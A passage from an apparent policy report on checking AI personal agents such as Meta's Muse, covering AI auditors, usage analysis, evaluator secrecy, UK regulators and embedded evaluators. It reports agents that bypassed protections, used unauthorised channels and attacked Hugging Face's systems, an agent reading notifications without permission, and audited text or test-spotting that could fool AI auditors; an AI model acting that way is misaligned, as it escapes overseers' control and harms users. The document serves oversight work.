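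### AI auditors that release only a verdict

Many faults that matter to users are hard to express as mechanical rules. Finding them requires reading the conversation, which a language model could do instead of a person.

A language model could act as a gatekeeper for private data, much as a good lawyer handles requests for a client's records. The lawyer asks who wants the information and why, reads the whole file, and hands over only what the request requires. A model could do this for millions of people at little cost. Unlike with a lawyer, you can test a model thousands of times before trusting it, record every answer it gives, and erase what it has read. It can also answer questions that nobody anticipated, whereas the cryptographic methods need a precise calculation specified in advance. Mistakes matter less if simple software limits what the model can release. For example, an auditor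 that can output only "pass", "fail" or "unsure" can't reproduce someone's emails, even if it malfunctions badly.

*Rapid fire governance*, an online essay about democracy and advanced AI, proposes AI systems that continuously audit AI companies and retain nothing when they find no wrongdoing, so that no trade secrets leak. The same arrangement could protect a person's inbox, but it would also erase the evidence a later investigator would need to discover that the auditor had missed something. An auditor that deleted its record of each case also could not detect that an agent had made the same borderline mistake with a thousand people, unless it kept at least a tally.

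*Open Watchbot Transparency*, a working draft, focuses more on who controls the auditor. Its "watchbots" are AI auditors that the public can inspect and help build, and that the audited company neither designs nor runs. Some would work inside a company's systems with access to private data. They would give the company a detailed report and everyone else a redacted summary. Others would use only public information and could publish freely. The draft leaves several questions open, including who pays, who is liable for a wrong verdict, and whether a service must stop when no watchbot is available.

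Working tools are narrower. *AgentPrivArena* (2026) introduces a checker that lists the information an agent has picked up from what it reads. Before the agent sends a message, a second component compares it with this list and decides whether to pass, abstract or block it. *AudAgent* (2025) runs on the user's side and checks an agent's handling of data against privacy policies. If a checker like AgentPrivArena's had been monitoring Robb's account, it could have detected that the address came from his profile and was being sent to a stranger.

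When faults are rare, even an accurate AI auditor can raise mostly false alarms. Suppose it judges 99% of faulty tasks and 99% of faultless tasks correctly, and one task in 10,000 is faulty. In a million tasks, it flags 99 of the 100 real faults, but also about 10,000 faultless tasks. Only about 1% of its flags are right, and a simple count of flags overstates the fault rate a hundredfold. If the auditor releases only its verdicts, nobody can tell the real faults from the false alarms without asking the affected users for permission to look at their data.

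Manipulation is a harder problem. The auditor reads text written by the audited agent and by any stranger who emailed the user, and some of it may steer the auditor towards the wrong verdict. Goyal and colleagues cite earlier research showing that an audited party can strategically tamper with the evidence, and conclude that auditors should test whether the evidence is faithful. But a model given only a log has little to test it against.

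A provider that picks the auditing model, writes its instructions and decides when to run it can considerably influence the verdict without altering any log. If the auditor comes from the same model family as the agent, it may also miss the same problems. *Rapid fire governance* suggests having several independently made AI systems check one another. This is sensible, but if each runs on its own maker's servers, several more companies can read the inbox. Running them all inside an enclave, on published code, would avoid this.

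### Developers' analysis of their own users

AI companies already learn how people use their products by having AI systems read private conversations on a large scale and release only summaries. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain et al., 2024) describes Anthropic's tool for this, now called Anthropic Insights, which analyses millions of conversations without human reviewers reading them.

The tool has Claude, Anthropic's model, answer a fixed set of questions about each conversation. Software then clusters similar answers and drops any cluster with too few conversations or accounts, and Claude describes the rest. In 2026, Anthropic let three outside groups use the tool to ask their own questions: a laboratory at Stanford, another at Oxford, and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Each study covered about 250,000 conversations from April and May, according to Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling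 independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026). The researchers received descriptions and tallies but not the conversations themselves. Anthropic could object on grounds of privacy, misuse, confidentiality or accuracy, but otherwise had no say over what they published.

Outsiders can check some of this by reanalysing the exact outputs that the researchers received, which Anthropic has published. Anthropic also told the researchers what it had redacted or removed, which was between 1.8% and 3.4% of the clusters it reviewed in each study. Those figures exclude one question that it withdrew entirely because the wording had probably produced misleading answers. Privacy specialists at Imperial College London spent two weeks trying to identify users from the outputs and failed, though they linked one cluster to a popular open-source project.

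Outsiders can't check whether Claude answered the questions correctly. Anthropic (2026) admits that errors are hard to catch because no one can read the underlying conversations. The researchers tested their questions on WildChat, a public collection of chats, but some questions that worked well there produced misleading categories on real Claude traffic. Anthropic also warns in the appendix that Claude tends to find a problem when asked for one, so a cluster's description may label agreement with a user "uncritical sycophancy". Tamkin and colleagues had measured accuracy on conversation topics but never validated judgements of how the model behaved, which an audit needs. Anthropic advises against using the clusters to measure how common a harm is.

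The privacy protections are also rules of thumb, and small gaps remain even when the software works as intended. For example, if a cluster of 100 conversations shows 70% with low frustration and 29% with medium, a reader can infer that the remaining conversation had high frustration. Anthropic does not count this as a harm unless it exposes someone. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) found that layered safeguards of this kind can still leak private facts about a person, and they argue that the Imperial College audit did not rule this out.

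Liu and colleagues built an alternative, Urania, that has a formal privacy guarantee. It groups conversations with a differentially private algorithm, adds noise to the size of each group and skips groups whose noisy size is too small. A language model then chooses up to five keywords for each sampled conversation from a preset list. The system adds noise to the keyword counts, and a model writes the summary from the most frequent keywords alone. Since that model never receives a conversation, it can't repeat one, and the guarantee holds even if the language models ignore their instructions. The total ε is the sum of the ε values for the grouping, the group sizes and the keyword counts.

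This protection is a serious drawback for an audit, because Urania finds patterns shared by many people and an auditor is often looking for something that happened to a few. A new fault that affected 20 users would probably form too small a group to appear in the results, and the list might have no keyword for it.

In Anthropic's pilot, outsiders chose the questions but had to trust that the software ran as described and that the sample was fair. Google's enclave system lets outsiders inspect the processing, but Google presents it as a tool for the developers of AI products, who would choose the questions. An independent audit would need outsiders to both choose the questions and inspect the processing. It would also need records from personal agents, whereas Anthropic's pilot covered chats and coding sessions.

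### The auditor's secrets

Bucknall and colleagues argue that outside evaluation works only if it protects the secrets of both the evaluator and the company that owns the model. The company wants to protect its model's weights, design and training data, any of which may help an evaluator. The evaluator wants to protect its test questions and methods, but the company has reason to watch the evaluator to make sure it stays within agreed limits. Bucknall and colleagues call it a mutual privacy problem when each side needs something the other wants to hide.

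Bucknall and colleagues illustrate the danger with the Volkswagen emissions scandal. Volkswagen fitted cars with software that recognised the official test from signs such as the speed and the position of the steering wheel, and changed how the emission controls worked at other times. An AI company would hardly need such software, because evaluators usually test a model through the company's own servers, where the company can see every question. Some companies offer not to retain the data, but the researchers could not establish whether evaluators get that option or whether anyone could verify it.

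This applies to the tests with invented sellers and buyers. If Meta could tell which Marketplace listings belonged to auditors, it could have Muse take special care with those. Meta runs both the agent and the marketplace, so auditors would struggle to hide their listings. Watchbots are also less straightforward as a result, because a company can study a published one and train its agent to satisfy it. One compromise would be to publish the watchbot's code but keep the test cases secret.

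Bucknall and colleagues consider two objections to evaluators keeping their methods secret. The first is that the public may need to see an evaluator's methods to judge its work. They reply that an accreditation body could vet evaluators instead. The second is that companies know their models best and could help evaluators who confided in them, a point Anthropic made in 2023 about an audit by METR, then called ARC. Bucknall and colleagues accept that secrecy may lead evaluators to rediscover what the company already knows, but think independence may be worth the duplicated work.

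Proposed solutions include a neutral intermediary that sees everything, cryptography and enclaves. An early demonstration by Trask and colleagues used an enclave to hide a model's weights from the evaluator and the test from the model's owner, but it could run only benchmarks and revealed the model's architecture. With a personal agent, the evidence also contains the secrets of users and bystanders, who are not parties to the agreement between company and auditor. An arrangement that fully satisfies both parties could therefore still expose the keyboard buyer.

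### Faults that none of these methods catch

If the columnist Jason Aten was right that Muse read the notifications on his Mac without permission, and the activity log contained no trace of it, audits that rely on the log would miss it. A differentially private count would add noise to a count of zero. An enclave would run the correct program on an incomplete log, and a zero-knowledge proof would correctly show that the incomplete log followed the rules. An AI auditor would read the log and pass it.

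Only a second record kept by someone other than Meta, such as one on the Mac itself, could expose the gap. Multi-party computation could let the two sides compare their logs without showing them to each other.

Other faults can't be confirmed even with a complete log. An auditor with access to the location of Robb's phone could tell that "Yep I'm here!" was false, but this would mean tracking him all day. No sensor would show what Robb meant when he put his address in the template. To learn what other users expect an agent to do with an address, an auditor will have to ask them.

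## What can governments and regulators check?

Matt Robb and Meta could each choose whether to share their copy of his activity log. A data-protection authority can order a company to hand over such a record, which no university or consumer group can do. So far, authorities have mostly talked to the makers of personal agents and asked for promises. The best-documented example is Britain, where several regulators dealt publicly with Muse when Meta launched it there in November 2026.

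### Legal powers and their use

The GDPR lets national authorities demand information, inspect companies, order changes and impose fines. Britain kept these powers after leaving the European Union, and its data-protection authority, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), uses them by issuing formal notices. The table shows what the ICO could do if a sale like Robb's went wrong in Britain.

| Power | What the ICO could do | Announced use on AI agents by early December 2026 |
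|---|---|---|
| Demand information | Make Meta produce the seller's permissions and the rule under which the Sentinel passed the address | Enquiries about agent testing and deployment; the ICO has not said whether it issued formal notices |
| Inspect | Enter Meta's premises, examine its systems and interview staff | None |
| Order changes | Require Muse to withhold an address until the seller accepts an offer | None |
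| Fine | Charge up to £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | None |

The ICO does use its stronger powers in other fields. It fined Reddit £14.47 million in February 2026 (Buza and Giardini, 2026, *Global Digital Policy Roundup*). In October, it issued an enforcement notice to London's Metropolitan Police, whose officers had shared personal information through an unapproved platform. That month it also issued a reprimand, which carries no fine, to Staffordshire Police for giving a domestic abuse victim's home address to the alleged abuser.

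The law also requires companies to show that they comply, as William Malcolm, an executive director at the ICO, stresses in *Developers creating agentic AI services for consumers reminded to meet their data* (2026). This duty could spare a regulator much of the sampling that an outside auditor must do to find rare faults. The ICO could ask for the results of any tests Meta has run, and criticise Meta if it had not run any.

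Two other British regulators have powers over personal agents. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) enforces consumer law, and since April 2025 it has been able to rule on breaches itself instead of going to court (Cochrane, *Consumer protection under the DMCCA*, 2026). It can fine a company up to 10% of its global turnover, and the law firm Ashurst notes in *Free agent?* (2026) that this applies whether a person or an AI agent misleads the customer. By November 2026, the CMA had opened 20 investigations under these powers and imposed about £12 million in fines (Slaughter and May, *CMA Announces Three More Consumer Protection Settlements*, 2026). The first eight cases concerned online pricing, and AI products are a new priority.

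The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) can intervene when a company offers regulated financial services without authorisation. It warned on 24 November that companies are not exempt because they call themselves technology providers, according to The Paypers' *FCA outlines agentic AI expectations for UK firms*. A company offering an agent that moves money or arranges a loan might therefore need the FCA's authorisation.

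### The ICO's work before Muse arrived

In January 2026, the ICO published a report on a future in which personal agents pay for goods and book flights. According to Biometric Update's *UK ICO launches report, unveils plans to foster responsible agentic AI*, the ICO expected the technology industry to supply the tools for monitoring and auditing these agents.

Most of the ICO's detailed work concerned the models that agents run on. Its supervision programme, set up in 2025, covered 11 developers. The ICO chose them based on their likelihood of breaking the law, their share of the British market and their use of riskier training data. In October 2026, it reported that ten of them had changed their practices or committed to do so: Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cohere, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Stability AI. It paused its talks with the eleventh, xAI, after opening a formal investigation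 into the company's Grok system. That investigation was still under way in October.

The changes include clearer information about data use, better ways for people to exercise their rights, and tougher assessments of safeguards. The ICO counts promised changes as well as finished ones, so ten out of ten does not mean that all ten now comply. The ICO also acknowledged that current training practices make it technically difficult to comply with British data-protection law, and has raised this with the government. A developer could make all these changes and still release an agent that gives its user's address to strangers.

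At the same time, the ICO confirmed that it was making enquiries about agents with OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the AI Security Institute, a British government body that tests AI models. Some agents had reportedly bypassed protections, used unauthorised communication channels and accessed outside systems, including those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The ICO asked developers and their testing partners what risk assessments and safeguards they had in place.

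The ICO also launched a six-week call for evidence on how organisations manage the data-protection risks of agents, covering security, transparency, accountability, automated decisions, fairness and lawful data use. The answers will inform guidance due in spring 2027 and a later statutory code of practice on AI and automated decision-making. The call closed on 20 November, and Meta launched Muse in Britain four days later. British users will therefore have had the agent for months before the ICO explains in detail how the law applies to it.

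The ICO, CMA and FCA also work with Ofcom, the communications regulator, through the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum. In a March 2026 paper, the forum argued that agents need to produce auditable records and should receive data only on a need-to-know basis, according to Mondaq's *The DRCF's Quiet Warning To Businesses On Agentic AI* (2026). The forum added that readers should not take the paper as a sign of policy. In a firmer letter to ministers on 16 November, it said it expects companies to approach regulators early, meet the legal requirements before launch and assess later changes against them, according to Legal 500's *Meta’s Muse And The Regulation Of AI Agents In The UK* (2026).

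### Muse in Britain

People had downloaded Muse more than 10 million times by the day it launched in Britain, according to CNA's *AI agents could trigger financial regulation for tech firms, UK watchdog says*. That day, the ICO's chief executive, Paul Arnold, announced that Meta had committed to "a voluntary monitoring and reporting scheme". The ICO's *Statement on UK launch of Meta Muse* (2026) says the scheme will let the ICO scrutinise "the technology, the user experience and feedback" while Meta develops the product.

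Little else about the scheme is public. Arnold did not say how often Meta will report, which faults it must disclose, or whether the ICO will see activity logs. He also did not promise to publish Meta's reports. Since the scheme is voluntary, Meta could presumably withdraw without breaking the law, although the ICO could then demand the same information by formal notice.

Much of what Meta reports to the ICO may stay private, even though anyone can ask the ICO for documents under freedom-of-information law. The Data Protection Act 2018 makes it an offence for the ICO's staff to disclose non-public information about an identifiable business without lawful authority, such as the company's consent or a sufficient public interest. The ICO could ask Meta to agree to publish totals, such as the number of complaints about wrongly disclosed addresses. These totals need not identify anyone if they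 are large or contain added noise, and outside researchers could compare them with their own tests.

In the week before Muse's British launch, Reuters reported that Meta employees had raised concerns about the agent. Muse had sent one message containing random bank account balances, and had reminded an employee to answer a relative's message on the encrypted messaging app Signal. Most of the problems apparently came from a bug that Meta has since fixed, according to The Paypers' *Meta brings Muse AI agent to the UK with retail partners* (2026). Under a good reporting scheme, the ICO would learn of faults like these before the press did. It is not publicly known whether Meta had told the ICO about them.

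The CMA's talks with Meta led to a public change in Meta's British terms, which now require the company to use "reasonable skill and care" in providing Muse, according to Media Drum World's *Meta's Muse AI shopper* (2026), which relays reporting by *WIRED*. They also warn that Muse's outputs may be inaccurate and that it may not complete actions as intended. These terms give an auditor only a vague standard. A lawyer for Robb could argue that reasonable care rules out telling a buyer "Yep I'm here!" without knowing where the seller is, while Meta could point to the warning about inaccuracy.

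LBC's *Regulators issue warnings after UK brands sign up to Meta’s AI assistant* reports that Sarah Cardell, the CMA's chief executive, said the authority now had to "examine carefully how Muse actually works in practice". The CMA could begin with invented accounts, like any other auditor. It may then want real conversations, because its own advice to businesses recommends reviewing them. *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* says that when a business uses an agent to process refunds, someone with suitable experience should regularly review the exchanges. This may protect consumers, but it also means that another person reads their messages.

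The FCA wanted to test Muse before the launch. Its head of innovation, Colin Payne, told *WIRED* that Meta had declined a suggestion to try the agent in the FCA's sandbox, where companies test products under the regulator's supervision. Payne said that such tests usually take weeks or months to plan and that Meta had told the FCA of its plans only the month before. A Meta spokesman said the company had "engaged constructively" with the relevant regulators.

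Days before Muse arrived, an AI agent in the sandbox bought nine mini margherita pizzas from Papa John's using Lloyds Bank and the payment company TrueLayer. The customer's mandate capped spending per transaction and per month, and the agent received no account security details. Muse pays with the customer's bank card, which has no such built-in limits. The sandbox order let the regulator watch the payment controls in use before millions of people depended on them, though one order is not enough to establish how often an agent makes mistakes.

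Checking an agent once before launch isn't enough, because its maker can change it afterwards. Legal 500 gives the example of a budgeting assistant that starts recommending loans, which could make it a credit broker. Similarly, giving an agent access to an inbox means it also handles other people's data. Legal 500 also suggests that contracts between agent providers and businesses specify which changes need a new assessment and which records each side can see. The voluntary scheme could help the ICO keep up with such changes, provided Meta reports them before they take effect.

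The ICO and CMA also advise users to start with limited access, check which actions need approval and look at what the agent remembers. This is sensible for someone in Robb's position, but it doesn't help the keyboard buyer, who had no settings to check. Malcolm does ask users to think carefully before sharing other people's information, so the buyer's protection would depend partly on how careful the seller is.

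### The Global Privacy Assembly's resolution

Data-protection authorities from many countries coordinate their work through the Global Privacy Assembly. In November 2026, the Assembly adopted a resolution on agentic AI, meaning AI systems that take actions. According to the Italian journalism site LSDI (2026), Canada's privacy commissioner, Philippe Dufresne, was its authoring sponsor, and members adopted it in a closed session. The ICO co-sponsored it. Hong Kong's commissioner also helped draft and sponsor it, according to the Hong Kong newspaper am730.

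The Assembly adopted the resolution in the week beginning 16 November, though the accounts cited here don't establish the exact day. LSDI dates the Brussels conference to 16 to 18 November, while Cyprus News Agency's *Συμμετοχή Επιτρόπου Προστασίας Δεδομένων σε Διάσκεψη της Global Privacy Assembly* (2026) gives 16 to 19 November for the Cypriot commissioner's attendance. Malcolm, writing on 24 November, said that the Assembly had adopted the resolution "this week", which cannot be right if he meant the week in which he published, because the conference had already ended.

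The resolution restates that data-protection obligations apply to agents and emphasises human oversight. It urges organisations to consider privacy risks when they design or use agents, and encourages developers to look for new ways to reduce them. This continues earlier work by Dufresne, who sponsored a resolution on human oversight of AI decisions in 2025, according to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada. The Assembly also adopted a resolution on privacy-enhancing technologies, according to *AI and Education* by CNIL, the French data-protection authority.

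The Assembly's resolutions do not bind Meta or any other company, and they do not change national law. The Assembly also cannot fine anyone. Its resolutions may still influence the guidance that members write for their own countries, such as the ICO's in 2027. But a duty to "consider" privacy risks would give an auditor little to check, because a company can consider a risk and then accept it.

### Other governments

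The European Union has the most extensive rules, but they are spread across several laws. In August 2026, the AI Office, part of the European Commission, gained powers to enforce the AI Act against makers of general-purpose models, as Buza and Vaithyanathan (2026) report in *Global Digital Policy Roundup*. The office can demand documents and run its own evaluation of a model. An evaluation could reveal that a model tends to disclose addresses, but it would not explain what happened in one person's account. In the same month, the Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine, which brings it under the strictest rules of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. In October, the Commission was still consulting on procedures for enforcing the AI Act, as Buza and Taha (2026) report in *Global Digital Policy Roundup*.

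The GDPR still governs the personal data that agents use, but it may change. On 21 October, the Council of the EU, which represents the member states, agreed its position on amendments that would clarify when organisations may use personal data for AI. The amendments would also allow some use of sensitive data in developing and operating AI systems, with safeguards, and give organisations more time to report data breaches. Negotiations could begin only once the European Parliament had adopted its own position, according to Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin's *Two-Minute Recap Data Protection Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026).

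In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that mislead consumers about their data. An FTC official confirmed to Reuters in September 2026 that the agency was investigating AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic. The FTC can make companies hand over internal documents in such an investigation, but outsiders may learn little unless it ends in a public complaint or settlement.

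Robb lives in Toronto, so Canada's privacy commissioner would be an obvious authority for him or the buyer to approach. Under Canada's existing federal privacy law, the commissioner can recommend changes but cannot order them or impose fines. Canadian privacy authorities published findings on OpenAI in May 2026, about three years after they opened a joint investigation into ChatGPT, according to Buza and Giardini. A bill for a new privacy law, the Protecting Privacy and Consumer Data Act, followed in June 2026 (Buza and Vaithyanathan).

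In May 2026, China issued "implementation opinions" on the standardised development of intelligent agents. Documents of this type usually direct ministries and local authorities towards a policy. Companies tend to take them seriously, but penalties normally come from other laws. The opinions are therefore better evidence of what the government wants than of how it checks agents.

### Why give the job to public regulators?

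A regulator can obtain evidence from both sides of a transaction, which helps when a provider's log has gaps. During an investigation, the ICO can demand information from anyone who holds relevant evidence, so it could ask a bank for the payment record or a retailer for the order and compare either with Meta's log. Some of this evidence should improve as companies adapt to agents. The FCA wants financial firms to work out how to recognise a customer's agent and establish what the customer has allowed it to do.

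Regulators also have a duty to people who never chose the product. The keyboard buyer has no contract with Meta for Muse and no log to donate to researchers, but under laws like the GDPR he could complain about how his data is used. Any arrangement that depends on users' consent could easily overlook him. A company that pays for an audit may have little interest in how its product affects people who aren't customers.

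A regulator can order a company to change its product for everyone. If a university published a study showing that Muse discloses addresses too early, Meta could disagree and do nothing. If the ICO reached the same conclusion, it could order Meta to change Muse and fine the company if it didn't comply. Meta could appeal, but it would have to answer the evidence.

### Objections to relying on regulators

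The ICO has roughly a thousand staff to oversee every British organisation that handles personal data, so they could never read a meaningful share of agents' conversations. They don't need to, because one change to Muse affects all its users. An inspector can examine its permission system, test it with invented sales and request a sample of logs. Regulators' shortage of people who understand agents well enough to ask for the right records is a more serious problem.

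Enforcement can also take years. The ICO fined TikTok £12.7 million in 2023 over children's privacy, and TikTok accepted the fine only in September 2026, after withdrawing its appeals. Meta could rebuild Muse many times in that time. Voluntary talks are faster, which is the best argument for the ICO's present approach. In 2025, Meta agreed to let British users choose between consenting to targeted advertising and paying for a service without it. The ICO (2025) said Meta had also cut the subscription's starting price significantly during their talks.

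In 2024, Meta paused its plan to train AI on British users' posts at the ICO's request, then resumed three months later after making it easier to object. The Open Rights Group, a British campaign group, had asked the ICO for a binding order to stop the training unless users opted in. The group's *ICO fails UK Meta users and allows social media giant to resume* argues that the regulator let users down. Both episodes suggest that Meta will make changes under pressure, but that talks may end in a compromise that requires less than an order would. However, an order could fail on appeal and achieve nothing.

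National borders also make oversight harder, because an agent's provider, servers, user and bystanders may all be in different countries. Laws like the GDPR partly address this, because they can apply to a foreign company that offers services to people in the country. Authorities can also act together, as the Finnish, Dutch and Norwegian authorities did in May 2026 when they fined the ride-hailing company Yango €100 million. But an authority can only protect people whom its law covers, and countries with weak privacy laws or poorly funded regulators may benefit little from work done in London or Brussels.

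The hardest problem for a regulator is that it depends on what companies report. Meta has the logs, decides what to test and can choose which problems to describe in a voluntary report. Formal powers help, because knowingly giving a false answer to an ICO information notice is a crime, but that offence does not cover voluntary reports. Even a truthful answer may leave out something the regulator did not know to ask about.

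Regulators can use complaints from users to decide where to look. For example, Jason Aten claimed that Muse read his Mac notifications without permission. A regulator could reasonably ask Meta for its log and Aten for the permission record on his computer. If the two records didn't match, the regulator would have a reason to inspect. Most users will never compare their computer's records with their agent's, so a regulator that waits for complaints will hear mainly about faults that people notice.

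## What can commercial auditors and embedded evaluators check?

Meta decides what goes into its voluntary reports on Muse to the ICO, but an auditor working inside the company could look for things they leave out. Companies let outsiders in under two main arrangements. In a compliance audit, a company hires a firm to check its practices against a written standard. In embedded evaluation, outside assessors work inside the company for weeks or months and use some of its internal systems. Compliance audits are well established, but embedded evaluation is so new at AI companies that evaluators and companies spent the autumn of 2026 arguing about its terms.

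### Compliance audits

A company normally chooses and pays its own auditor, and the two agree what the audit will examine. A common example is a SOC 2 audit, in which accountants assess how a technology company protects its customers' data. Every SOC 2 audit covers security, but privacy is optional.

If Meta commissioned an audit of Muse, the accountants could check whether staff follow Meta's policy against looking inside a user's virtual machine. They could sample the occasions when an employee had opened one and ask to see the approval for each, without reading anyone's messages. Meta would receive the report and could decide who else saw it.

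The same audit could easily miss the keyboard sale, because the accountants would only check when Muse gives out addresses if the standard or Meta's own list of controls had a rule about it.

### Evaluators inside the company

Outside reviewers used to depend largely on what a company sent them. When METR reviewed an Anthropic risk report in 2025, its non-public evidence consisted of existing internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes the more ambitious aim of closing the gap between what evaluators and the company understand about its systems. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), the company compares the arrangement to regulators stationing examiners inside large banks. The comparison somewhat overstates METR's independence, because METR is at Anthropic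 by invitation, whereas a bank can't remove its examiners.

OpenAI named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors on 16 November. The table lists the terms of three of the arrangements at the two companies.

| Evaluator | What the company opens | Main limits | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Company computers, offices and internal tools for six staff | No customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | Anthropic has no veto but can require redactions in narrow categories |
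| Transluce at OpenAI | Selected models and their raw reasoning, alignment tests, and transcripts of training and test runs, for six weeks | OpenAI approves the staff and decides on requests for more access | Transluce controls the text; OpenAI can request redactions; no results on internal-only models |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Selected models, training data and monitoring systems, for six staff over four months | OpenAI pre-approves the employees with whom they can talk freely | Two reports; what employees say needs OpenAI's confirmation or independent evidence |

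Some AI companies and evaluators limit the financial ties between them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that neither the organisation nor its staff will accept payment, though OpenAI covers computing costs and supplies devices and a workspace. Anthropic's criteria rule out evaluators who hold its equity or depend on it financially. METR announced in August that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, so it can afford to work on such terms. Smaller evaluators may find this harder. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC in *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) that the field lacks a viable business model.

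### The dispute over who controls the findings

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that embedded evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match Anthropic's plan, and OpenAI said that assessors should have "editorial independence". More than 200 researchers signed a public letter saying that evaluators need, at a minimum, independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation.

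Both companies were less generous in private negotiations. Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that, as recently as 5 October, both wanted strict control over what evaluators published. The companies feared that evaluators would take trade secrets to competitors, and discussed having employees watch the embedded teams at work and barring evaluators from working at two companies at once. Some contracts already let a company block the publication of confidential information.

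Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions. It said that evaluators it had already worked with controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said that it was not seeking approval over the full text of reports, and that its standard practice was to redact confidential information and let evaluators disclose that it had made major redactions.

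These answers don't really contradict the report. A company can give up the right to approve the text and still remove the evidence readers need to judge it. A person familiar with past dealings told Reuters that what companies consider crucial trade secrets can overlap with the information needed to assess a model's risk.

Anthropic settled its terms with METR within days. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes three tiers of evaluators. Those in the lowest tier do narrow reviews and need approval to publish. Those in the middle tier see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions. Those in the top tier also get employee-level access. METR can publicly dispute a redaction as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is in the lowest tier. Anthropic said it would consider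 promoting SecureBio after its current review, which gives SecureBio a reason to please Anthropic, even if nobody intends it.

OpenAI's terms fall short of Altman's promise. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, pointed out that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, according to HeadTopics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors, and that they can ask to talk to other employees.

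Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) argues that a company with the final say over much of what an assessor examines isn't facing an independent investigation. The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI, but OpenAI's own documents support the factual part of this criticism. OpenAI concedes in a footnote to its announcement that METR's assessment will be narrower than METR had proposed. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but objects that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments, so by that measure the pilots are mostly research and include little auditing.

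Employees may also hesitate to help. OpenAI fired three people that autumn for breaking its rules on sensitive information, but two of them believed they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this. CNBC reported that one of the two, Mikita Balesni, wrote on X that former colleagues were now afraid to speak.

### What these evaluators could learn about a personal agent

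METR has no access to customer data at Anthropic, so it cannot read what Claude Duet did in a user's inbox. The restriction protects users, because six more people would otherwise have access to their conversations. Attackers stole a key to public AI models from METR and later probed its infrastructure, though METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. An evaluator holding data from thousands of inboxes would be a much more attractive target.

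Embedded evaluators could still learn a good deal without personal data. They could run an agent on invented accounts while reading its internal calculations, which might reduce the number of conversations they need. With the source code, they could also check whether the activity log records everything the agent reads, which would help with a dispute like Jason Aten's over his Mac notifications. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as offering assessors source code and monitoring systems where an evaluation needs them.

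Nobody has asked them to do this for consumer agents. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) is about whether models try to subvert the mechanisms that control them or their successors. METR is looking for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. These questions are important, but an agent could pass every such test and still send a stranger to Robb's home. The terms above also concern Anthropic and OpenAI, not Meta, which runs Muse.

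The best example of what an on-site visit can achieve is METR and Redwood Research's investigation of the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI first planned for two days on site, but the researchers noticed gaps in the transcripts, returned twice and received a more complete set on the last visit. They had so much to read that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which their report described as less reliable than human researchers. Auditors would face the same difficulty with a sample of personal agents' logs large enough to include rare faults.

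### Laws and agreements that create a market

Companies have more reason to buy audits if a law requires or rewards them. Illinois has enacted such a law, SB 315. The California entries in the table describe two bills as they stood in 2025, and legislators often change bills considerably before the final vote.

| Measure | Who is covered | What is audited | Start | Does it reach a consumer agent's use of personal data? |
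|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 813, California | Developers who volunteer | Models and applications, against the standards of a state-approved private body | No compulsory audit | Only if the private body includes it |
| AB 1405, California | AI auditors | Nothing directly; auditors must enrol with the state | 1 January 2027 | Only when someone commissions such an audit |
| SB 315, Illinois | Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million | Compliance with the law | 1 January 2028 | Probably not |
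| White House accord | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceXAI | Safety practices | Signed 29 September 2026 | Not expressly |

SB 813 originally offered certified developers a defence in lawsuits over personal injury or property damage. That defence would be of some use to a company that feared being sued over a cyberattack, but of little use in a case like Robb's, where the harm was a disclosed address and a wasted evening.

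AB 1405 would create a public register of auditors and a way to report their misconduct, which could help a consumer group choose an auditor or a regulator spot a bad one. It would not require any provider to hire an auditor.

According to MINT Lab's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July, and the law will require large developers to commission independent audits and publish summaries. It concerns the safety of frontier models, so an auditor would probably examine a company's precautions against disasters and leave the way its agent handles a user's inbox to privacy law.

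AVERI, an auditing institute led by the former OpenAI researcher Miles Brundage, endorsed the bill. It argues that credible audits require deep and secure access to non-public information, and has defined four levels of audit assurance. MINT Lab also describes a pilot in which, according to three Google DeepMind employees, "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". Keeping prompts hidden in this way would help an auditor who tests Muse with invented buyers, provided the marketplace didn't reveal that the buyers were invented.

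The White House accord covers Meta, and its wording might also cover personal agents. Signatories pledged to monitor whether their systems follow human intentions, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). An agent that keeps giving out an address after its user has told it to stop is not following that user's intentions. But the accord is voluntary and a page long. It doesn't specify how evaluators should do their reviews, so Meta could satisfy it by having someone test Muse's model for hacking skills.

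### Licensed private regulators

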